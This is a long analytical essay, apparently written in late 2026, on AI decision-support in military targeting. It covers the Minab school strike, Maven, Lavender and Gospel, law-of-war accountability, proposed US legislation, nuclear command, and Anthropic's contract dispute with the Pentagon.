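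The UN mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a stray missile. It also concluded that US forces had not taken every practicable step to check whether the building was a military target (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that this strike was a war crime, and that another on the same day, which killed 22 civilians at a sports complex and nearby homes in Lamerd, was one too. Central Command denies carrying out the Lamerd strike. The White House and the State Department rejected the report (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*).

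Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the mission found the US had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Lotz's account of the same findings doesn't mention this. If Reuters is right, an old database entry would be only part of the explanation, because someone must also have supplied a more recent claim about the commander.

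The Pentagon is best placed to resolve these differences, but it had published no findings by 23 October. President Trump told reporters on 7 March, without providing evidence, that Iran was responsible (ProPublica). Within days, an American official described a preliminary finding of US fault and a formal investigation. An official later told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In May, Cooper told Congress that the attack "correlated" with a US strike. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections.

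None of these accounts shows that a language model wrote, summarised or ranked anything about the school. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* relays an account that explicitly rules out the language model as the cause and blames old data and a hurried process. The Decoder, however, repeats the claim that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. If so, the school could have been among them, though its record was already wrong before any model processed it.

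Maven's logs could settle much of this if they record which component added the school to the recommendations, what text the officers read, and whether that text included the record's age. The Pentagon could publish those facts without revealing much about how it finds targets.

### The pace of the Iran campaign

According to White House figures that Klare cites, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. That leaves about 8,000 in other categories. The White House said all were legitimate military targets.

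The campaign was most intense in its first 24 hours, with more than 1,000 strikes, about three times the daily average over the 38 days. But planners also had the most time to prepare the first day's preplanned targets. Nobody had to identify the Minab compound in a hurry that morning, and reviewers could have corrected its record at any time in the previous several years.

According to Bloomberg, Maven cut the time needed to compile proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Some of the saved time could have gone into rechecking the sites. If each site took an analyst 45 minutes, 30 analysts could recheck 1,000 in just over three eight-hour days, though they would need recent imagery and some buildings would take much longer. That is a small effort for a campaign of this size, so the number of targets alone doesn't explain why nobody caught the error.

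The number of strikes also does not show how much AI mattered. In an "AI-assisted" strike, software might have found an unknown launcher, or an officer might have used Maven to view a building that analysts had listed years earlier. The Pentagon has not published how many strikes fell into each group, or how many began with text from a language model.

### Central Command adds more AI checks

Since the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the software, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The command has also added more publicly available information about civilian activity and strengthened its procedures for updating information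 on planned targets before a strike.

These changes mostly use AI to cast doubt on a target, which is easier to defend than using it to propose one. An automatic comparison with a public map might have flagged the Minab school.

But staff reportedly ignored warnings before the strike. The published description of the changes doesn't cover whether an unresolved warning now blocks a strike, or who may dismiss one. If the software flagged one target in ten during a campaign of 13,000 strikes, staff would have 1,300 warnings to resolve, and a command that valued speed might start dismissing them in batches.

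Maven also cannot correct outdated entries in the military's authoritative databases by itself. An analyst could see a warning in Maven while the official record still called the building a barracks, and anyone using that record through other software would get the old label. Something similar happened in 2019, when the analyst's correction went into one tool and the error stayed in another. The remedy is a procedure that updates the official record after each confirmed warning and alerts everyone who has copied it.

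### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Journalists have reported an error rate and a review time for Israel's war in Gaza, but not for the Iran war. Both figures come from Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers.

The officers described Lavender as a machine-learning program that gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It learned the traits of known members, such as sharing a messaging group with a known militant or changing phones often, and looked for them in other people. At its peak, it had marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

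The army approved wide use after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90% of them correct. Officers said they then spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. At that speed, one officer could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If the sample's error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking their sex would catch few of those mistakes, because the people reportedly misidentified included civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant, and many of them would have been men.

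The error rate is also a poor guide to the number of civilians killed. Abraham's sources said that early in the war the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant and often struck people at home. A strike on a correctly identified militant could therefore kill a whole family. Commanders set that limit, and a more accurate program would not have changed it.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said analysts must examine each target independently. The officers' descriptions of Lavender's use are detailed and broadly consistent, but they come from six anonymous people and cannot establish how every unit worked. The original sample and the approval logs would show whether the program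 scored people and how long reviewers took.

Gospel recommended buildings and other structures as targets, not people. In 2023, Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said that the army had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that during the 2021 war the system produced 100 a day and the army attacked half of them. This is a rare public figure for targets that the army didn't strike. But it doesn't show how well people reviewed the recommendations, because the other half may have been unsound, unimportant or postponed.

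Neither Israeli system relied mainly on generative AI. They are still relevant to language models because both reportedly nominated targets faster than people had before, and a language model could do the same using reports and intercepted messages. The Gaza figures don't show how often such a model would be wrong, because it would work from different data and make different mistakes.

### Maven in Somalia

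Airwars has examined whether overall civilian harm changed after the US began using Maven. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that harm from US strikes in Somalia increased after the software arrived, and finds no evidence that it reduced harm. Katrina Manson's book dates Maven's arrival at Baledogle Airbase to December 2017. This early version used computer vision to recognise objects in drone footage, not a language model to write assessments.

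For each incident, Airwars researchers gather local news, social media posts, witness accounts and official statements, assess how well they support the claim, and record a minimum and maximum number of civilian deaths. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* lists 302 declared US actions since 2007, 99 alleged incidents of civilian harm and between 91 and 167 civilian deaths. The number of strikes that used Maven remains classified, so outsiders can compare the periods before and after its introduction but can't tell which strikes used it.

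Official casualty figures would be nearly useless for such a comparison. By early 2020, US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of operations in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in one strike on 1 April 2018 (The Intercept, 2020). Its internal documents listed reports that at least 18 civilians had been killed or wounded in the first half of 2019. The timing of the acknowledged strike, four months after Maven arrived, doesn't show that the software was used in it.

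Other things changed at about the same time. Common Dreams cites a count of 48 US airstrikes in Somalia during Barack Obama's eight years as president, an average of six a year, and 63 in 2019 alone. Even if the average harm from each strike had stayed the same, civilian deaths would have risen about tenfold. In 2017, some months before Maven arrived, the Trump administration had also loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia. Record-keeping changed too. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism had originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, and a change in who collects reports can affect how many incidents come to light.

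Comparing deaths per strike would partly correct for the larger size of the campaign, but it could also hide part of Maven's effect. If the software found more targets, it may have caused some of the extra strikes, and a per-strike figure would not show the deaths those strikes added. Researchers therefore need deaths per strike to judge accuracy and total deaths to judge the harm to civilians.

A stronger study would compare units that received Maven with similar units that operated under the same rules but received it later. If civilian harm changed only in the first group, the software would be a more likely cause. Iraq and Syria can't serve as the comparison because Maven arrived there in the same month. Airwars' result challenges any claim that computer vision brought an obvious fall in civilian harm in Somalia, but it doesn't rule out that harm would have risen even more without it.

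Shabibi also describes a case in which the software may have identified an object correctly but the attack was still wrong. In October 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat. He told NPR that they were farm labourers going home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

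If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly found a vehicle but could not identify who was inside. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Better object recognition would help, but it wouldn't show whether the people in a vehicle were fighters.

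### The nominations that never became strikes

| Campaign | Recommended by software | Struck | Rejected as unsound | Reported mistakes or harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | About 1,000 on the first day, reportedly | More than 13,000 targets in 38 days | Not published | Minab; also Lamerd, which Central Command denies |
| Gaza, Lavender | About 37,000 people marked, reportedly | Not published | Not published | About 10% of names in a checked sample, reportedly |
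| Somalia | Not published | 302 declared US actions since 2007, many before Maven | Not published | 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, by Airwars' estimate |

The empty column matters because very different systems can produce the same number of mistaken strikes. Suppose two commands each carry out 1,000 strikes, 10 of them on the wrong target. Reviewers in the first command received 20 unsound nominations and stopped 10, while those in the second received 200 and stopped 190. Anyone who saw only the strikes would rate the commands equally, even though the first has better nominations and the second has much better reviewers.

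Successful checks are also less visible than failures. If Maven's warnings had prevented strikes on ten other schools on the first day, nobody in those schools would know, and investigators would have no strike sites to examine. Supporters of the software can reasonably complain that public evidence is biased against it. But the Pentagon holds the records that could correct that bias, so its silence shouldn't count in the software's favour.

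The cases still show how errors get through. A correction can sit in the wrong database, staff can trust a recommendation too much, and a correctly detected vehicle can carry the wrong people. The cases can't show how often these errors happen, or whether they are more common with AI. The Belgrade embassy bombing also resulted from outdated records, long before Maven existed, so the Minab strike alone doesn't prove that the software made such mistakes more likely.

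To find out, a command would have to log every nomination, including its source, the date someone last confirmed it, any warnings, and the reviewer's decision and reasons. It could publish the totals after a delay without naming any targets. Staff would also have to investigate a random sample of rejected sites as thoroughly as the sites that were struck, since a rejection may have spared either a school or a missile launcher.

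## Whether commanders can answer for decisions a model shaped

A log of every nomination would also help a military investigator or a court, because the law of war judges commanders largely by what they knew, or could reasonably have found out, before they attacked. Software can make more information available to a commander, but it can also make a crucial report harder to find.

The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran are not parties to it, but Bill Boothby, a retired senior Royal Air Force lawyer, argues in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (2026) that its rules on sparing civilians bind all three anyway. The United States accepts the duty to take precautions as customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and regard it as obligatory. But Kumar (2026),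 in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, points out that the Pentagon describes the duty more loosely than some allies do. Australia, France and the Netherlands read it as requiring accurate intelligence about protected sites before an attack, while the standard in the Pentagon's Law of War Manual is good faith based on the information available at the time.

### What an attacker has to know

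Commanders may attack only military objectives, a rule called distinction. Under Article 52 of the Protocol, a building is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". An attacker therefore has to know what people are doing in the building now. A model can collect the reports that bear on this and show their dates, but it can't determine how much doubt is acceptable, and the law sets no percentage. If software rates a warehouse 85% likely to hold missiles, somebody still has to decide whether the other 15% is reason enough to hold fire. If there is doubt about a school, house or place of worship, the Protocol requires the attacker to presume that it is civilian.

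Even a strike on a real military objective is unlawful if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Software can help estimate, for example, that a strike on a bridge would probably kill six people in the houses beside it. The military advantage might be large on the morning an enemy brigade is due to cross and close to nothing a day later, and judging that requires knowing the commander's plan. Even if both estimates are right, no formula determines how many civilian deaths delaying the brigade would justify. A language model can write that the expected harm is not excessive, but this is a value judgement, and an officer who signs the document takes responsibility for it.

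Software affects the third duty, to take precautions, the most. Article 57 gives this duty to the planners who assemble a strike as well as the commander who approves it. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Where several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. A model could help with precautions by finding a school's website or comparing two satellite images, but a person must still decide when the staff have checked enough.

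### The reasonable commander

The law considers what commanders knew when they acted, because judging them only by results would make every honest error a violation. In 1944 troops under the German general Lothar Rendulic burned much of northern Norway to slow a Soviet pursuit that never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge in 1948, because he could honestly have judged the destruction necessary on the information he had. Later courts and military lawyers put more weight on whether the judgement was reasonable, asking what a reasonably well-informed commander in the same position would have done, making reasonable use of the available information.

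As Boothby applies the standard, investigators must judge planners on the information available to them at the time, but attackers are also responsible for obtaining as much relevant information as they can. Not knowing something is therefore a poor excuse if an ordinary check would have revealed it.

Commanders may rely on other people's work, and an officer launching missiles from hundreds of miles away isn't expected to inspect the target in person. But commanders must assess how reliable their intelligence is. *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) argues that this duty extends to the software that processed the intelligence, and that having a human decision-maker doesn't satisfy it if an opaque or poorly tested system determines what that person sees.

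Not every commander can be expected to audit a language model, but a command could test the model on the task and tell officers what it tends to miss, so that they can check for those errors. How much checking is reasonable depends partly on how much time they have. A crew with two minutes to stop an incoming missile may have to trust the screen, but a staff that spent months choosing targets for the first day of a war can't blame a lack of time for failing to check.

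Lawyers sometimes judge a commander's mistake by asking whether other commanders might have made it too. The Cipher Brief's *This Is What Happens When the Basic Rules of War Are Ignored* uses that comparison to separate a reasonable error from a reckless one in an Israeli strike. The comparison is less useful when every headquarters runs the same model, because the model may lead all their commanders to the same mistake. A court would do better to ask what check was available and why nobody made it.

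A commander who refuses sound advice to strike breaks none of these rules, because the law of attack never obliges anyone to attack. Superiors may be angry about the missed opportunity, but that is a matter of military performance, not law. Refusing a sound warning is legally riskier. A commander who dismisses it only to keep to the schedule has been told of the danger and done nothing to resolve it. But overriding the warning on better evidence, such as live video of soldiers raising a launcher in the yard, can be lawful even if the decision later proves wrong.

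### A possible duty to use AI

The last case is a commander who has a useful tool but leaves it switched off. Some supporters of military AI could argue that this breaches the duty to take precautions. They could reason that if the law requires every feasible precaution, and a tool that finds civilians is available and works, then using it is feasible and therefore required.

There is some authority for holding commanders responsible for decisions a model shaped. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal wrote that commanders must set up an effective intelligence system and, as Völkerrechtsblog recounts, make sure their forces use available technical means to identify targets properly. The report was advice to the prosecutor, not a court ruling, and the committee did not have language models in mind, though nothing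 in its reasoning excludes them.

Suppose a staff has 1,000 sites to strike, 20 of which contain civilians that the records don't mention. Human review finds 12 of the 20. A tested tool would find four more, along with 100 false alarms. If an officer needs 20 minutes to resolve each warning, the 104 warnings would take one officer about 35 hours, or ten officers about three and a half. A commander who could easily wait that long would struggle to explain why they didn't run the tool. With 10,000 false alarms, the ten officers would need about two weeks of working around the clock, and the case for a duty to use the tool would be much weaker.

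Even in the favourable version, the duty is to verify the target, so a commander who can do that equally well without AI is free to do so. Journalists identified the Minab school from public sources. The duty also depends on rank. Kumar cites commentators who note that a measure feasible for a very senior commander may be beyond a junior one's authority. A battalion without access to the tool would therefore not be at fault, though the headquarters that withheld it might be.

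A duty to use an AI tool would not oblige a commander to follow its recommendations. Precautions exist to spare civilians, so they could require a commander to run a search for schools or compare the civilian risk at two possible targets, but not to bomb the building at the top of a list. The argument for such a duty is also weak when a command needs AI to check targets only because it used AI to nominate more than its staff could review. Striking fewer targets a day would be another feasible precaution.

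### How lawyers judge the Minab strike

Lawyers who have analysed the Minab attack mostly agree that old data don't excuse it. They disagree about which rule the attack broke and whether anyone committed a crime.

Joseph Orenstein, writing for Just Security, considers the strike a violation of distinction on its face, because the target must actually be a military objective and the school was not one. He adds that the United States considers a reasonable, good-faith belief sufficient. Boothby also thinks the attack appears to have breached the ban on attacking civilians. Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School Strike*, doubts that it did, assuming the attackers honestly mistook the building for part of the naval base. He thinks proportionality doesn't help decide the question either, because an attack based on a mistake has no real military advantage to weigh against the deaths.

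There is much more agreement about precautions. Rona finds a violation almost certain. Orenstein finds it hard to see how the attackers did everything feasible when they used years-old data on a fixed site whose conversion was visible in public satellite images. He thinks AI may have given an old label "a false aura of analytical confidence". He also notes that a military lawyer who reviewed the same stale record would not have found the error, so he sees the failure as institutional and not simply one person's. Separately, he asks whether anyone reassessed the target between missile impacts, as the duty of constant care might have required.

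Boothby would leave it to the official inquiry to decide whether the attacker took enough care, and says that Iran appears to have breached its own duties by putting a school so close to a military compound. Even if it did, the attacker still had a duty to verify the target.

The sharpest disagreement is over liability for war crimes. Orenstein thinks a prosecution under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), would probably fail because the statute requires intent and knowledge. The attackers meant to hit the building but apparently did not know it was a school. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that a gross failure to verify can itself be evidence of intent or recklessness, and that this failure was so obvious that the people involved could hardly deny having at least accepted the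 risk.

Lawyers dispute whether recklessness, meaning consciously taking an unjustifiable risk, is enough for a war crime. Kumar, of Human Rights Watch, relies on a 2003 ruling by the Yugoslavia tribunal that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts wilfully. The US military generally takes "wilfully" to mean deliberately. The UN fact-finding mission based its war-crime finding on a reckless failure to verify the target, which in its view made the attack indiscriminate. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. One difficulty is that "indiscriminate" usually describes an attacker who doesn't care what gets hit, but the mission also found that US forces had aimed at this particular building.

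| Analysis | Distinction | Precautions | War crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orenstein | Violated on its face, though the US allows for good faith | Hard to reconcile with the duty | Unlikely under the Rome Statute |
| Boothby | Appears violated | For the inquiry to decide | Only with intent and knowledge |
| Rona, March | Probably not violated | Almost certainly violated | Doubtful internationally; arguable under US law |
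| Kumar | Depends on good faith | Probably violated | Possible if those responsible were reckless |
| Asser Institute | May be an attack on civilians | Plainly violated | Gross failure can help to prove it |

The Asser Institute claims more than the public evidence supports. The school looks obvious to anyone who studies that one site, but this doesn't prove that staff working through 1,000 sites recognised and accepted the risk. Evidence of warnings could change that assessment. Orenstein wrote in March that command responsibility was unlikely without evidence that someone had specifically warned commanders. If CNN's sources are right about the ignored alerts, the officers who saw them knew that the record might be wrong. That supports a charge of recklessness better than one based on knowledge, because an alert about old data would not have shown them that a school was there.

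These answers depend on who saw which screen, and investigators need time to find that out. Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that this law is not suited to giving the public the immediate legal clarity it wants after an attack that kills civilians.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm done by a learning machine whose makers and users could not have predicted its behaviour, so nobody could fairly be blamed. The gap takes a different form with decision support, because a person approves the strike. An error like the one at Minab can pass from analysts to a contractor's software, into a model's summary, and then past a lawyer to the commander. Everyone who handles the error contributes to the deaths, but perhaps nobody has the knowledge that a criminal conviction requires.

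Rona thinks this spreading of responsibility is itself dangerous, because people who don't expect to answer for a mistake have less reason to prevent it. He also points out that the armed forces face few of the pressures that regulators, lawsuits and the risk of losing customers put on companies outside the military.

The gap is older than AI. In 2015 an American aircraft repeatedly struck a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. As Kumar recounts, the US military found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement or the law of war, but said the label "war crimes" was typically for intentional acts and imposed only minimal discipline. AI may make intent harder to prove by adding more people and steps between the error and the strike.

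Commanders remain responsible for their forces as a principle of military command, but their criminal liability is more limited. The Rome Statute requires that a military commander knew or should have known of a violation. Orenstein describes a higher bar, that the commander knew of a violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it, but the Statute applies that test to civilian superiors. Under either test, someone under the commander's authority must first have committed a crime. If six people each made an honest mistake, there may be no crime for the commander to answer for. Rona notes that the ICC would also have no jurisdiction over Minab, because neither the United States nor Iran has joined it.

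Rona argues that the US War Crimes Act covers Minab because it incorporates a 1907 rule requiring attackers to take all necessary steps to spare buildings dedicated to religion, art, science or charity. The rule doesn't mention schools, though he thinks it can include them, and he doesn't explain what state of mind the offence requires. The Act allows the death penalty for war crimes that cause death, so no time limit would prevent a future administration from prosecuting.

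Orenstein prefers a charge of dereliction of duty under military law. Prosecutors would have to prove that a person had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and neglected it, but not that the person intended to hit a school. This charge is more promising for errors that pass through software, but it applies only to uniformed personnel, not to a contractor's engineers or civilian intelligence analysts. Prosecutors would also have to tie the failure to a particular person. A command could make that easier by naming, for each target, one officer who must confirm the building's current use before a strike, and by recording who dismisses each warning.

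State responsibility doesn't require a guilty individual. A government that violates the law of war owes full reparation, whether the error began with an analyst, a supplier or a model. The UN mission urged both Iran and the United States to compensate victims fully, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). The United States has often made voluntary payments instead, which admit no wrongdoing. The United States therefore owes an answer for Minab, but Rona thinks neither criminal nor state accountability is likely.

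### How far advice may lawfully bind

Under the law of attack, the legality of using decision-support software depends on whether people can still verify the target, weigh the harm and hold fire. The law doesn't mention how binding the software's advice may be. The first three steps on the scale, which are information, lists of options and ranked recommendations, all let people make these judgments. They are lawful if the staff do make them, but a command that gives reviewers no time to check a fixed building may break the law even though its software only advises.

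At step four, a strike goes ahead unless someone vetoes it. The lack of a veto doesn't show that anyone has checked the target, so this is lawful only if people have already done so and a veto can still stop the attack. At step five, commanders must give written reasons for refusing a recommendation. For a recommendation to strike, this is acceptable only if "I am not sure this is a military target" counts as a sufficient reason. Requiring a commander to attack despite such a doubt would conflict with the presumption that schools and homes are civilian.

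Step six can be lawful, because existing law has no general rule that a person must approve each shot. A ship's crew can take most of its precautions before switching on an automatic missile defence, by clearing the area and limiting what the system may engage. Doing the same for buildings chosen from a database is very hard, because a barracks can become a clinic after the last human check. The duty to call off the attack continues until it is too late to stop the weapon.

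A model's warnings can lawfully bind a commander at any step, even by cancelling a strike automatically, because the rules on attack do not require the strike to go ahead.

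## Who can set limits, and how firmly they hold

The law of war doesn't specify how much weight a commander may give to software, so for the United States any firmer limit has to come from Pentagon policy, acts of Congress, suppliers' contracts or agreements with other states. Contracts caused the most prominent dispute of 2026, when the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for keeping two limits on the use of Claude, though neither would have stopped Claude from recommending a building to bomb.

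| Source of limits | Does it reach software that only recommends? | Who enforces it? | Who can waive or change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon policy (Directive 3000.09) | Largely not; it covers weapons | The Pentagon | The Pentagon |
| Legislation, if Congress passes it | Yes, in the House committee's version | The Pentagon, with Congress watching | Congress, though the Pentagon would write the detailed rules |
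| Suppliers' contracts | Only if the contract says so | The supplier, if it learns of a breach | The two parties; the Pentagon can also change supplier |
| International agreements | Some do, but those don't bind | Each state, for itself | Each state |

### A directive written for weapons

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and last updated it in 2023. Its central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. The directive requires realistic testing, trained operators and controls they can understand. It does not require a human to approve every shot, although people often say it does. Most weapons that can choose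 their own targets must also pass two reviews by senior officials, one before formal development and one before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive those reviews when the military need is urgent.

Suppose Maven lists a warehouse as a likely missile store, an officer approves the target, and a cruise missile flies to the coordinates. The directive treats the missile as semi-autonomous because it attacks only what a person has selected, and such weapons are normally exempt from the senior reviews. The directive does not cover how the officer came to select the warehouse. It also excludes systems that are not weapons, and on the ordinary reading the software that produced the list is one of these.

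That reading may be too narrow for Maven, which can send an approved target and the order to fire directly to an artillery unit. The software, network and gun arguably form one weapon system. But as long as an officer approves each target, that system would still be semi-autonomous, so Maven would fall under the testing rules but would not need senior review.

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says planners used to ask software how to strike targets they had already chosen. Now, he says, they also ask it what to attack and what to attack it with. Previously, many planners with different expertise checked one another's work, and Clark thinks it is almost impossible to see how AI weighs the factors they considered.

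The directive also binds only people who rank below those who can rewrite it. Hegseth's January strategy created a board that can waive any requirement not set by statute, which would seem to include the directive's requirements. Program managers have to comply until someone uses that power, so the directive matters a good deal in daily work, but it is weak protection against leaders who want to move faster.

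### What Congress has proposed

The House Armed Services Committee tried to close the gap in its version of the annual defence bill, which it approved on 4 June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). The bill would have the Pentagon revise the directive to cover mission planning. The new guidelines would apply to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force". The committee named operational planning, target development, weaponeering and engagement recommendations as examples.

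The most important words are "materially influence". They would cover a summary that steers an officer towards a target without recommending anything, so a command couldn't avoid the rule by relabelling its nomination tool as a summary tool. But the language Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes requires the Pentagon to write guidelines without specifying their contents, so the department could comply with a page asking for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in planning software.

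Bill Bender, a retired general and former Air Force chief information officer, told the magazine that these tools need legislative oversight "at a minimum". He also worries that Congress will be slow to loosen restrictions as the tools improve. That concern is a good reason for a statute to set procedures, such as who must test a tool and what records they keep, and to leave the list of approved tools to people who can change it within weeks.

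The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its own version of the defense bill on 10 June. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision from Senator Mark Kelly to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The committee's text mostly follows another bill, by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, but includes substantial parts of Kelly's. It would require systems that enable commanders and operators "to exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

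According to the Arms Control Association, the committee would also require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the system, a fallback to manual control, and records of the data and logic used to select targets. It would write the directive's review process into law, so Hegseth's waiver board could not waive it. In the same text, the committee urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

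Most of these safeguards suit a weapon better than a staff tool. An operator can stop a drone in flight, but a stop button doesn't help once an officer has read and believed a misleading paragraph. Kelly's phrase has a similar limitation, because a law can make commanders responsible for a strike without giving them the time or evidence to judge it.

The most detailed text is the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S. 4697), a bill by U.S. Senator Adam Schiff. It covers weapon systems that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets or courses of action". Each engagement or class of engagements would have a designated commander, who would be accountable however much the AI had contributed. The software would have to show operators, in real time or close to it, the quality and sufficiency of the data behind its output. If Maven had worked that way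 in February, operators should have seen the age of the record on the Minab school.

But S. 4697 exempts systems that are not weapon systems from nearly all of these requirements, along with systems whose "sole purpose and outcome" is identifying potential targets. Together, the two exemptions could cover most of Maven. A chat tool that summarises reports isn't a weapon, and a tool that flags possible launchers only identifies them. A tool that ranks the launchers does more than identify them, so to exempt it the Pentagon would have to argue that it isn't a weapon either. These exemptions are odd in a bill whose scope includes the word "recommend". A short amendment could fix this by covering any software that contributes to a decision to strike, whether or not it legally counts as a weapon.

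None of this was law by early December. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging lawmakers to put robust limits into the final act. The House committee released a negotiated text on 8 December. *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) reports that the House Rules Committee planned to take it up the next day, while the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation.

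In that text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the titles on procurement and research list no section on AI in decisions to use force. The nearest entries are a pilot programme on data security for AI systems and a plan for drone-centred reconnaissance formations. But recent defence acts have put most of their AI provisions in a later title on cyber matters, so the lack of a section here doesn't show that the negotiators dropped either committee's language.

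### Nuclear decisions

Nuclear weapons already have their own rules. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. The defence act for 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out such a decision. This policy guides the department but creates no offence. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement has no means of verification, and neither government defined "control".

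The Senate committee would go further and prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate proposal to ban using AI to target nuclear weapons.

A launch ban rules out the most extreme arrangement, in which software fires without a person, but it would still allow a president to receive a model's assessment that an attack is under way and its recommendation to retaliate. With perhaps ten minutes to decide, the president would have little else to go on. In September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the warning to be a false alarm and reported it as one. He had no authority to launch, but his judgement mattered because the warning passed through him to the people who did.

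The word "informing" in the 2022 promise is therefore at least as important as "executing". S. 4697 uses both words and would forbid removing a human from the chain of actions critical to either. The ban would explicitly cover intelligence analysis and operational planning. But the exemption for systems that are not weapons also applies to this ban, and an early-warning model isn't a weapon. A court or a Pentagon lawyer could read the exemption as excluding much of what the ban would otherwise cover.

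### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the usage policy for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon had told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses", and Anthropic had agreed to drop most of them but kept those two bans.

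Anthropic's main argument was about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that existing law did not account for what AI can do, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The company also said that giving up these limits would contradict its values and founding purpose, an objection that better test results would not remove.

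The Pentagon's argument was about who decides. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, wrote in a memo that Anthropic could disable the model or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that the company wanted a role in approving operational decisions. He later said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon that officers would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either limit. If that was the offer, the Pentagon was right to reject it. A commander can't wait on the phone while an executive decides, and the executive would know far less about the situation.

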